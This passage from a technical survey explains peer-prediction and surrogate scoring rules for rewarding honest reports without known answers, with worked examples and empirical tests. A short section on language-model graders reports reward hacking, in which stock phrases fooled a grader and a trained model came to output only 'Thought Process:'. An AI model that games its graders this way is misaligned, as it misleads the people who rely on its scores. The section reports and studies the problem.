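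The number of tasks needed depends on how close to full truthfulness the organiser wants to get, not on how many values a signal can take. With a finite number of tasks, the truthfulness guarantee is only approximate, while the determinant mechanism's is exact.

### When a higher average isn't enough

All these guarantees, like the peer truth serum's, hold only for the average score. In the restaurant example, an honest diner scores below zero under the determinant mechanism 2.1% of the time, while someone who always reports h scores zero. If the site bans anyone with a negative score, always reporting h is safer. Correlated agreement has the same weakness. With two restaurants, an honest diner gets the lowest possible score 7% of the time, and a diner who always reports h never does.

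Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard, stochastic-dominance truthfulness. It requires that when the peers are honest,

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(score from any other strategy ≥ t), for every threshold t

Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much they value each extra point.

The lottery from the previous section, in which the score becomes the chance of winning a fixed prize, meets this standard. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of the added randomness with sensitivity, how much the average score changes with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. For output agreement on 100 tasks, a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Dividing the tasks into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers part of the loss.

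For two answers they also propose a new mechanism, enforced agreement, that needs no lottery:

1. The organiser decides in advance how many h reports each participant's set should contain.
2. If a participant reports h too often, the organiser changes randomly chosen h reports to l until the number is right. If l is too common, the organiser does the reverse.
3. The participant earns a point for each report that then matches the peer's.

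Suppose a diner has had 13 good meals and 7 bad ones, and the target is 10 of each. The table gives the expected number of matches with an honest peer.

| Diner's strategy | Output agreement | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Always reports h | 13.0 | 10.0 |

If the diner is honest, the site changes three h reports to l. If the diner always reports h, the site has to change ten without knowing which meals were bad. Any dishonest strategy replaces some likely matches with less likely ones, which lowers the chance of reaching any given threshold. The proof works for any target if the two participants' signals are positively correlated. With three or more answers, the guarantee generally fails. Honesty can still have the highest average score, but the organiser has to know how likely each peer signal is, given the participant's own.

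Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulations based on people's judgements of whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Fifty simulated workers each labelled 50 of 500 compounds, and more effort cost them more. The organiser paid a fixed bonus for each score above a threshold, which about a quarter of scores exceeded. Enforced agreement with this bonus achieved a given level of effort for less money than any other mechanism they tried, including those that paid in proportion to the score. Its advantage over proportional payment was largest at high levels of effort. Among the mechanisms that meet the new standard for two answers, it was also the most sensitive, except when both answers were almost equally common. For a dataset of tweets with four possible labels, the most sensitive was a version of the peer truth serum with a lottery for each task. The simulated workers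 chose how much effort to make but always reported honestly, so the simulations did not test whether the mechanisms discourage lying.

The new standard applies only when one participant deviates and the peers are honest. If all the diners always report h and the target is 10 of each, everyone gets 10 matches, fewer than the 11.2 expected from honest reporting. But if the site sets the target at 13 and 7 to reflect the usual share of good meals, always reporting h gives everyone 13 matches, while an honest diner with 13 good meals expects 12.5. The standard also doesn't cover prizes for the highest-ranked participants. Participants' scores are correlated, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a dishonest strategy could change those correlations enough to improve someone's chance of finishing first, even while making them less likely to reach any given score.

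## Surrogate scoring rules when the error rates are known (2017–2023)

Under the payments in the last section, a less accurate critic can earn more than a more accurate one. Surrogate scoring rules instead aim to give each report, on average, the same score that a strictly proper rule would give it if the truth were known. Their basic form requires a reference whose error rates the organiser knows, such as an AI grader that people have tested on a sample of answers.

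### Scoring against an unbiased proxy

An earlier proposal was to score forecasts against an estimate of the true probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, had in mind questions that take years to settle, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They also wanted to help intelligence agencies hire good forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. Their main rule is the Brier score with the outcome replaced by a proxy t, a number between 0 and 1:

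1 − (q − t)²

Forecasters do best by reporting the average value they expect the proxy to take. The rule is therefore strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true probability. An unbiased proxy can still be wrong on any particular question. For example, if the true chance is 70%, a proxy that is equally likely to be 50% or 90% is unbiased.

Such a proxy is hard to find. Witkowski and colleagues suggest moving the average forecast away from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. In their example, a coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads, and two people each flip it once in private. If both get heads, each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, but their combined evidence supports about 76%. The right adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Witkowski and colleagues turn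 an average forecast m into m² / (m² + (1 − m)²). This formula suited earlier forecasting data, but it would turn the 68% in the coin example into 82%, which is too high.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. With 30 questions, the proxy identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the Brier score with actual outcomes. With fewer than five questions, the proxy did slightly better than the Brier score, probably because its scores depend less on luck. The test covered only ranking, and they note that paying forecasters by this method would bring back the dishonest equilibria of peer prediction.

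### Correcting a biased reference

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, allow a biased reference and instead correct the score. Suppose reviewers estimate the chance q that a solution to a maths problem is correct, and an AI grader then accepts the solution (Z = 1) or rejects it (Z = 0). The grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, so e+ = 0.2 and e− = 0.1.

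A reviewer who is 90% sure that a solution is correct expects the grader to accept it with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

If the organiser applied the Brier score directly to the grader's verdicts, this reviewer's best report would be 73%. Even a reviewer certain that the solution was correct would do best to report 80%.

The corrected score, in the version that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is

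φ(q, 1) = [(1 − e−) × S(q, 1) − e+ × S(q, 0)] / (1 − e+ − e−)

φ(q, 0) = [(1 − e+) × S(q, 0) − e− × S(q, 1)] / (1 − e+ − e−)

where S can be any strictly proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the solution is correct and 0.19 if it isn't. The corrected scores are

φ(0.9, 1) = (0.9 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.19) / 0.7 ≈ 1.219

φ(0.9, 0) = (0.8 × 0.19 − 0.1 × 0.99) / 0.7 ≈ 0.076

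For a correct solution, these scores average 0.8 × 1.219 + 0.2 × 0.076 ≈ 0.99. For an incorrect one, they average 0.1 × 1.219 + 0.9 × 0.076 ≈ 0.19. Both averages match the true Brier scores. The score of 1.219 is above the Brier score's usual maximum of 1 because it offsets the low scores given when the grader rejects a correct solution.

To prove this in general, suppose first that Y = 1. The grader accepts with probability 1 − e+ and rejects with probability e+. Multiplied by 1 − e+ − e−, the average score is

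(1 − e+) × [(1 − e−)S(q, 1) − e+S(q, 0)] + e+ × [(1 − e+)S(q, 0) − e−S(q, 1)]

The terms in S(q, 0) cancel, which leaves

[(1 − e+)(1 − e−) − e+e−] × S(q, 1) = (1 − e+ − e−) × S(q, 1)

Dividing by 1 − e+ − e− gives S(q, 1). If Y = 0, the grader accepts with probability e− and rejects with probability 1 − e−, and the same steps give

e− × [(1 − e−)S(q, 1) − e+S(q, 0)] + (1 − e−) × [(1 − e+)S(q, 0) − e−S(q, 1)] = (1 − e+ − e−) × S(q, 0)

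The average score is therefore right for each true outcome, and so for any mixture of the two. A reviewer who believes the solution is correct with probability p expects the same score as if somebody were going to reveal the truth, and does best by reporting p.

The organiser needs to know only two error rates, whereas the method of Miller and colleagues requires the whole prior. The incentive to be honest also doesn't depend on what the other reviewers do.

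The formula divides by zero when e+ + e− = 1, which Liu and Chen show is exactly when the verdict carries no information. A grader that accepts everything, for example, has e+ = 0 and e− = 1. If the sum is greater than 1, the formula still works and in effect reverses the verdicts. For a grader that is always wrong, φ(q, 1) equals S(q, 0).

The correction comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), a machine learning paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues on training classifiers when some labels are wrong. They replaced the usual loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, with a corrected loss that on average equals the usual loss on the true labels. On artificial data, their methods achieved over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels corrupted. They proved the formula for e+ + e− below 1, and Liu and colleagues extended it to sums above 1 and applied it to scoring rules.

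An organiser who only wanted honest reports could more simply convert a report q into the forecast 0.1 + 0.7q of the grader's verdict and score that forecast with a strictly proper rule. The surrogate score also estimates the score the report would have received against the truth, so the organiser can combine it with scores from settled questions.

### The cost in variance

A corrected score is right on average but varies more than a score against the truth. For a given report, Liu and colleagues show that its variance is

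Pr(Z = 1) × Pr(Z = 0) × [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − e+ − e−)²

In the example, this variance is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.8² / 0.7² ≈ 0.257. The same report scored against the truth has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 0.058. The organiser therefore needs about 4.5 times as many questions like this one to compare two reviewers with the same precision. The ratio is 2.0 for a solution with an even chance of being correct. It is 34 for one that is 99% likely to be correct, because scores against the truth would hardly vary, while the grader would still make mistakes.

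The error rates of real graders vary widely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors by the automatic graders used to train language models. They report that on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies the formula to these graders and others when the honest report and the true probability are both 0.9. It also includes the restaurant example, where another diner's meal is the reference for whether the kitchen is good.

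| Reference | e+ | e− | Score if Z = 1 | Score if Z = 0 | Variance compared with using the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.104 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| AI grader in the example | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.162 | 0.336 | 1.25 | −0.35 | 7.4 |
| Another diner's meal | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.29 | −0.71 | 10.7 |
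| Nearly uninformative grader | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.99 | −3.01 | 278 |

The variance grows without bound as e+ + e− approaches 1. Multiplying every score by 1 − e+ − e− would shrink the payments, but it would also shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad forecasts by the same factor, so comparing forecasters would take just as many questions.

### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. Each row gives the probabilities of the reference's possible verdicts for one true outcome. If E is this matrix and S(q) lists the proper scores that a report q would earn under each true outcome, the corrected scores are

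φ(q) = E⁻¹ S(q)

Multiplying both sides by E gives E φ(q) = S(q). Each row of this equation shows that, for one true outcome, the corrected scores average to the original score, which completes the proof.

In the example that Liu and colleagues give, the reference is right half the time and otherwise equally likely to give either wrong answer:

| True outcome | Reference: 0 | Reference: 1 | Reference: 2 |
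|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The inverse of this matrix has 3 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. When the reference gives outcome 0, the corrected score is therefore

φ(q, 0) = 3S(q, 0) − S(q, 1) − S(q, 2)

and the other two follow the same pattern. Take a forecaster who gives the outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a score of 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. The proper scores are 0.74, 0.14 and −0.26, and the corrected ones are 2.34, −0.06 and −1.66. If the truth is outcome 0, the corrected scores average 0.5 × 2.34 − 0.25 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 1.66 = 0.74, as they should.

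The matrix must have an inverse, so its determinant can't be zero. With two outcomes, the determinant is 1 − e+ − e−. With three outcomes, it can be zero even if the reference is informative, as with the "okay" essays in the last section.

Liu and colleagues warn that a single matrix of error rates is less likely to fit many questions when each question has several possible outcomes. The first option on one multiple-choice question usually has nothing to do with the first option on the next, so there is little reason to expect the reference's error rates to be the same for both.

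### When the assumed rates are wrong

Suppose the organiser believes that the grader rejects only 10% of correct solutions, when it really rejects 20%. Under the Brier score, a reviewer's best report is

[Pr(Z = 1) − e−] / (1 − e+ − e−)

where e+ and e− are the rates that the organiser assumes and Pr(Z = 1) is the real chance of acceptance. For a reviewer who is 90% sure, this is (0.73 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.79. If the organiser instead takes e+ to be 0.3, the formula gives 1.05, and the best possible report is 100%. With the logarithmic score, the second mistake would be worse, because the reviewer's expected score would rise without limit as the report approached 100%.

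Reviewers can exploit such a mistake only if they know about it, and Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to know a proxy's bias. But the mistake distorts the ranking even when everyone reports honestly. If the organiser assumes e+ is 0.1, a reviewer who says 79% about solutions that are correct 90% of the time will outscore one who says 90%.

The organiser can estimate the rates by having people check a sample of the grader's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample, and the same formula as for the best report, to correct the measured accuracy of language models. If the grader accepts 73% of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.73 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 90%.

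The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 correct solutions to test the grader on, the estimate of e+ would typically fall between 0.12 and 0.28. Even if the organiser knew e− exactly, the best report for a reviewer who is 90% sure could then be anywhere from 81% to 100%. With 1,000 correct solutions, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. (Liu and colleagues also have a way to estimate the rates from the reports alone, which the next section describes.)

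These mistakes have a larger effect when the grader is poor. In the example, underestimating e+ by five percentage points moves the best report from 90% to 84%. With the nearly uninformative grader in the table, the same mistake moves it to 60%.

A sample can also give the wrong rates because it comes from the wrong source. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the language model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The value of 1 − e+ − e− was about 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the confidence interval for the second figure included zero. Using one set of error rates for both models put the less accurate one ahead, with high apparent confidence. In a simulation where the two values differed by 0.3, correcting with shared rates gave a worse comparison than using the raw verdicts.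 A grader's error rates depend partly on whose answers it is grading, so an organiser can't treat them as fixed.

### Errors that reporters can foresee

The guarantee requires the grader's errors to be independent of the reviewer's signal, given the true answer, and the error rates to be the same for every item. Variation in the error rates does no harm on average unless reviewers can tell which items the grader is likely to get wrong.

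Suppose the grader accepts 30% of persuasive wrong solutions but only 5% of clumsy ones. If a fifth of wrong solutions are persuasive, the overall rate is still 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, so a random sample would confirm that e− = 0.1. Now a reviewer reads a persuasive solution and puts the chance that it is correct at only 20%. The chance that the grader will accept it is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

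and the best report is (0.40 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 43%. For a clumsy solution with the same 20% chance of being correct, the best report is 14%. Even a reviewer who has found the mistake in a persuasive solution, and is certain that it is wrong, does best to report 29%. The rule now pays reviewers for predicting what will fool the grader. More data won't fix this, because the average rates are already right.

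The same problem arises if the reviewer and the grader are both language models that tend to make the same mistakes.

There is good evidence that graders' errors vary with visible features. Gupta and Joshi report that one automatic grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As the models that wrote the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose from 32% to 83%. If it also rejected 17% of correct answers, it would accept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and its verdicts would be uninformative. Some language models used as graders accept answers that consist of a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

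When a model is trained against a grader, the pattern of the grader's errors matters a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed at random, compared with 76% without reversals. In another experiment, stock phrases could fool the grader, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". An organiser who knew the average error rates could correct for the random reversals but not for the errors caused by stock phrases.

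If the organiser can tell which solutions are persuasive, using separate error rates for each group solves the problem. With e− = 0.3 for persuasive solutions, the reviewer who believes 20% does best by reporting (0.40 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 20%. But each group needs its own checked sample, and the organiser has to identify the relevant features before the reviewers do.

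## Estimating the error rates from the reports alone (2018–2023)

An organiser who has no grader can use another participant's forecast as the reference. The correction formula then needs the error rates of a randomly chosen participant, which are unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often participants agree with each other, without checking any answers.

### Three frequencies for three unknowns

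Suppose several reviewers each estimate the chance that a solution to a maths problem is correct. To score one of them, the organiser picks another at random and turns that peer's forecast into a yes or a no, which serves as the reference, Z. A forecast of 90% becomes a yes with probability 90% and a no otherwise.

The organiser doesn't know the share of solutions that are correct, or the reference's error rates e+ and e−. Suppose the real values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For each solution, the organiser takes three peers and records whether the first says yes, whether the first two both do, and whether all three do. If the peers' answers are related only through the truth, these things happen with frequencies

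c₁ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

c₂ = 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.451

c₃ = 0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.1³ = 0.3587

The organiser sees only the three results and has to work backwards. Write u for the chance of a yes when the solution is correct, which is 1 − e+, and v for the chance of a yes when it is wrong, which is e−. Liu and colleagues show that

u + v = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.09261 / 0.1029 = 0.9

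u × v = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.008232 / 0.1029 = 0.08

The two numbers that add up to 0.9 and multiply to 0.08 are 0.8 and 0.1. The share of correct solutions is then (c₁ − v) / (u − v) = 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.

All three frequencies are necessary. Many combinations of values would produce the first, 59% yeses. The second shows that two peers both say yes more often than they would if their reports were independent (45.1% of the time instead of 34.8%). That could mean either that the peers are accurate or that the solutions divide more evenly into correct and incorrect ones, and the third frequency is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

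A fourth frequency would add nothing, because the first three already determine it:

c₄ = (u + v) × c₃ − uv × c₂ = 0.9 × 0.3587 − 0.08 × 0.451 = 0.28675

The same formula gives the fifth from the third and fourth, and so on.

The peers don't have to be honest or well calibrated. In this example they are too harsh, since calibrated reviewers would say yes 70% of the time. If all the peers always say yes, the three frequencies are all 1 and c₂ − c₁² is zero. It is also zero if they toss coins. In both cases the organiser can tell that the reports carry no information, and pays nothing.

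### The mirror solution

The equations give 0.8 and 0.1 but don't show which is u and which is v. If u is 0.1 and v is 0.8, the share of correct solutions comes out as 0.3, with e+ = 0.9 and e− = 0.8. Most solutions would then be wrong, and peers would usually misjudge both correct and incorrect ones. This case produces exactly the same reports as the real situation, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's argument about the two towns, so no amount of data can rule it out.

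Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the organiser also knows which of the two outcomes is more common. An organiser who knows that most solutions are correct can rule out the mirror error rates. Using the mirror error rates by mistake would make the Brier version of the surrogate score treat a report of 90% as if it were 10%, so a reviewer who is 90% sure that a solution is correct would do best to report 10%.

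If exactly half the solutions are correct, this knowledge doesn't help, because both solutions to the equations give a share of one half. Liu and Chen suggest adding tasks with known answers so that the share is no longer one half.

An organiser could instead choose the solution in which the peers are right more often than wrong. That works if most people are honest, but it makes relabelling an equilibrium again. If everyone reversed their forecasts, the organiser would pick the mirror solution and reward them.

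### What the mechanism guarantees

With unlimited participants and tasks, the surrogate score has the same expected value as the proper score against the truth if the peers' reports are informative. Honest reporting is then strictly best whatever strategies the others use, so the mechanism is dominantly truthful for uniform strategies.

Suppose all the other reviewers reverse their forecasts, so they say yes to 20% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. Because the organiser knows that most solutions are correct, the equations give e+ = 0.8 and e− = 0.9. The formula then undoes the reversal, and an honest reviewer still gets the proper score on average. By contrast, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, an honest participant loses money when the peer swaps labels. Reviewers also can't influence the error rates used to score them, because the organiser estimates those from other people's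 reports.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The tasks are independent and look alike in advance, and each participant is equally skilled at all of them.
2. Participants' signals are conditionally independent.
3. One outcome is more common than the other, and the organiser knows which.
4. Each participant uses the same strategy on every task.

The fourth can't simply be dropped. Liu and Chen prove that honesty can't be strictly dominant if strategies may vary from task to task. The reason is much the same as why no payment can ensure honesty among raters who know each other's reports.

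Conditional independence fails if reviewers rely on a shared cue. If every reviewer says yes to the 60% of solutions that are neatly written and no to the rest, all three frequencies are 0.6 and the equations return error rates of zero. The method finds whatever hidden variable best explains the agreement, and the reports don't show whether it is the intended one. The method can therefore also work without an objective answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of whether an essay is well written, where graders' opinions might be related only through the essay's quality.

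With more than two outcomes, the organiser has more to estimate. Three outcomes require eight equations, which have six solutions, one for each way of labelling the outcomes. To choose between the solutions, the organiser must know the order of the outcomes from most to least common.

### How much data it takes

With m tasks and n participants, the error in the expected score is at most of the order of

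1/n + √(ln m / m)

The first term arises because the three peers are different people, so picking one slightly changes the average error rates of those remaining. This matters less in a large group. The second term is sampling error.

In the example, with three reviews of each of 100 solutions, the estimate of e+ would typically fall between about 0.04 and 0.36. Using all three reviews to calculate every frequency, instead of one for the first frequency and two for the second, could narrow this to between 0.11 and 0.29. That is almost as precise as testing a grader on 100 solutions known to be correct. Since the formula divides by 1 − e+ − e−, Liu and colleagues recommend paying nothing when the estimate of that number is close to zero.

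More data doesn't fix the estimates if the assumptions are wrong. Liu and Chen compared the estimated error rates with the real ones on seven datasets from Prelec and colleagues, where the correct answers are known. The last two columns of the table give 1 − e+ − e−, which measures how informative the reference is.

| Questions | Real e+, e− | Estimated e+, e− | Real informativeness | Estimated informativeness |
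|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, group 1 | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| State capitals, group 2 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| State capitals, group 3 | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Art prices, group 1 | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
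| Art prices, group 2 | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Liu and Chen consider the estimates reasonable for everything except the skin lesions. They point out that the method detected an error rate above one half for one of the two answers about art prices. But the method never underestimated how informative the reports were, and for general knowledge it overestimated this by a factor of more than five. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, because the equations treat all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy.

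### Tests on 14 forecasting datasets

Liu and colleagues then tested whether surrogate scores match the scores forecasters would have received if the organiser had known the outcomes. They used the same seven datasets, four from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another geopolitical forecasting contest. They took each person's final forecast on each question and left out anyone who answered fewer than 15 questions.

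Surrogate scores rose steadily with true scores. The slope was 0.74 for the Brier score, 0.73 for the logarithmic score and 0.84 for a third rule based on how forecasters rank their own questions. A perfect match would give a slope of 1. Liu and colleagues fitted these lines to averages of groups of forecasters with similar true scores, so the slopes don't show how far an individual's surrogate score might be from the true one.

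A slope below 1 is consistent with the errors in the table. If the organiser thinks the reference is more informative than it is, the correction is too weak and the gaps between scores shrink. Multiplying every score by a constant would offset this without affecting anyone's incentives, and Liu and colleagues suggest 1.25.

For ranking forecasters, the correlation with true scores matters more than the slope. The correlation was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets under all three rules. Proxy scoring rules, the peer truth serum, correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism each reached that level on fewer datasets. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because these four mechanisms have different goals. The last three of the four were also designed for answers in categories and had to be adapted to probabilities.

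Even a high correlation leaves many mistakes at the top of the ranking. About 40% of the forecasters in the top 10% by surrogate Brier score were really in the top 10%, four times as many as a random selection would contain.

The advantage of surrogate scores over other methods shrank when data was scarce. Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of forecasters, so that each question had only four or five forecasts on average. Surrogate scores still had a correlation above 0.5 on more than half the datasets, which none of the other methods achieved. But under the Brier and logarithmic scores, proxy scoring rules had correlations above 0.8 on more datasets than surrogate scores did. Proxy scoring rules don't have to estimate error rates, so they depend less on the amount of data.

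The results also depend on how often the crowd was right. The majority was correct on 90% to 96% of questions in the Good Judgment Project and 86% to 93% in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, but only 58% to 76% in the other seven datasets. When the majority is right 95% of the time, an organiser could treat its answer as the truth and get nearly the same ranking, so success on those datasets is weak evidence for the more elaborate method. At least two of the nine high correlations must have come from the harder datasets, since only seven datasets were easy. An organiser who can't verify the answers can't tell whether their questions are more like those in the easy datasets or the harder ones.

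Nor do the tests show whether surrogate scores make people more honest, because they re-score forecasts that people had already made for other purposes.

### Choosing whose forecasts to average

If peer scores can identify better forecasters, an organiser can give those people more weight when combining forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked everyone by a peer score, kept the top 10% of forecasters for each question (or the top 10 people, if that was more), and averaged their forecasts.

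Across 14 datasets from the same three sources, this average had a mean Brier score of 0.225 when forecasters were chosen by their surrogate scores, compared with 0.290 for the average of all forecasters. Lower is better in this version of the Brier score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Dataset | Majority right | Average of everyone | Everyone, made more extreme | Top forecasters by surrogate score |
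|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, fourth dataset | 96% | 0.151 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second dataset | 86% | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.188 |
| State capitals, group 2 | 76% | 0.347 | 0.433 | 0.116 |
| General knowledge | 61% | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.474 |
| Art prices, group 1 | 62% | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.522 |

On the Good Judgment Project, moving everyone's average forecast away from 50% worked about as well as selecting forecasters. Selecting forecasters helped most on state capitals. The crowd was often wrong about these, so moving its average away from 50% did badly, but some people know their capitals and tend to agree with each other across many questions. On art prices, selecting forecasters made the average worse than answering 50% every time, probably because peer scores favour the people who hold most firmly to the common assumption that unfamiliar paintings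 are cheap.

Wang and colleagues also tried the other four peer scores and found no significant difference among the five. The mean Brier scores ranged from 0.221 to 0.230, with the determinant mechanism slightly ahead. The five methods largely chose the same people, with about half of the top 30% under one score also in the top 30% under all the others. The surrogate score's ability to estimate the true score brought no measurable benefit for this purpose.

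### Forecasting whether studies replicate

*Replication Markets* used surrogate scores to award real prizes. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the SCORE programme to rate how far the military could rely on some 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* asked volunteers to forecast whether claims from these publications would hold up if somebody repeated the study. Other researchers planned to repeat only about 100 studies with new data and test about 150 more on existing data, and the results would take at least a year.

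Earlier results suggested that people could make such forecasts. In four projects covering 104 studies, prediction markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of the replications, and surveys were slightly less accurate.

Each month, the volunteers answered surveys about batches of claims. The organisers ranked the volunteers by surrogate score and gave prizes to the best in each batch, long before any results arrived. They report that participation rose after the first prizes. The survey answers, weighted by surrogate score, correlated strongly with prices in markets on the same claims. This is encouraging, but the surveys and markets drew on the same pool of volunteers, who could have shared the same errors.

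The project fits the theory poorly in two ways. The proof covers average scores, but the project gave prizes to the top few. The theory also requires the organiser to know whether most claims would replicate, which wasn't obvious, since the share that replicated in earlier large projects ranged from 39% to 62%.

The markets instead handled missing outcomes by paying only on studies that somebody repeated, and dividing each payment by the study's chance of selection. If every study has a 5% chance, a successful bet on a selected study pays 20 times as much. This keeps honest forecasts optimal on every claim, but participants still have to wait for the results, and most of their bets pay nothing.

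### Markets that settle themselves

Surrogate scores need many similar questions. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a method for a single question, such as what effect a policy had. It uses the last forecast in a sequence as a substitute for the truth:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
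2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The organiser pays each participant for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, using the logarithmic score averaged over the probabilities in the final forecast.
4. The last k participants receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose a participant moves the forecast from 60% to 70% and the final forecast is 80%. The payment is 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.07. If the final forecast is 50%, the participant loses about 0.07.

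The final forecaster must see the earlier forecasts. In the restaurant example, a diner who has had a bad meal puts the chance that the kitchen is good at 21%. If the organiser scored that diner against someone who hadn't seen the report, the diner would expect the other person to say 45% on average, and would do better by reporting something closer to 45%. But if the other person sees the report and believes it, the diner expects that person's forecast to average exactly 21%.

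This gives participants a new reason to exaggerate, because doing so may pull the final forecast in the same direction and earn them more. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that at least k people forecast afterwards. Each brings independent evidence, so the effect of a single false report fades. The bound on that effect shrinks exponentially with k, and faster when each person's evidence is stronger. With the restaurant's probabilities, 31 later diners are enough under their formula to make honesty strictly best. To also have 100 scored participants on average, the organiser would set the chance of closing after each forecast at 1 in 131. Participants can't tell whether they will be among the last 31, so they all have a reason to take the forecast seriously.

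Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating at any point in the sequence when participants use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from the earlier forecasts. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, the scored participants earn zero because nobody has improved on it. Everyone swapping yes and no is also still an equilibrium.

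Unlike the surrogate mechanism, this design needs only one question and produces a combined forecast as it runs. But honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is best if the others are honest too, whereas in the surrogate mechanism it is best whatever they do. The design also requires more of participants, who must share a common prior, be risk-neutral and be able to infer what each earlier person saw from how the forecast moved. As in the surrogate mechanism, their signals must be conditionally independent. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market with people, and called such tests the most important next step.

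## Experiments with people (2010–2025)

It is hard to test whether these payments make people more honest, because the payments are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Most experimenters have therefore chosen tasks where they know the true answers, and compared these payments with flat pay.

### Recognising things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which items they recognised from a list that included world leaders, alcohol brands and film comedies. A third of the items were fictitious, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken.

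In an online experiment with 117 students, some participants earned a flat 25 cents per item. Others earned $1.50 per point of the truth serum's information score and saw the payment after each answer. Two other groups earned money under the same schemes, plus 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
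|---|---|---|
| Flat | 58% | 24% |
| Flat, plus a bonus for claiming recognition | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus the same bonus | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum cancelled almost all of the bonus's effect. A laboratory experiment with 133 people gave similar results, although it paid $25 to the top third of scorers instead of paying for each answer. Participants under the truth serum also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, so they may have improved partly because they took more care. Some errors were probably sincere, since even under the truth serum 54% of participants claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", which is close to the real word "interjection".

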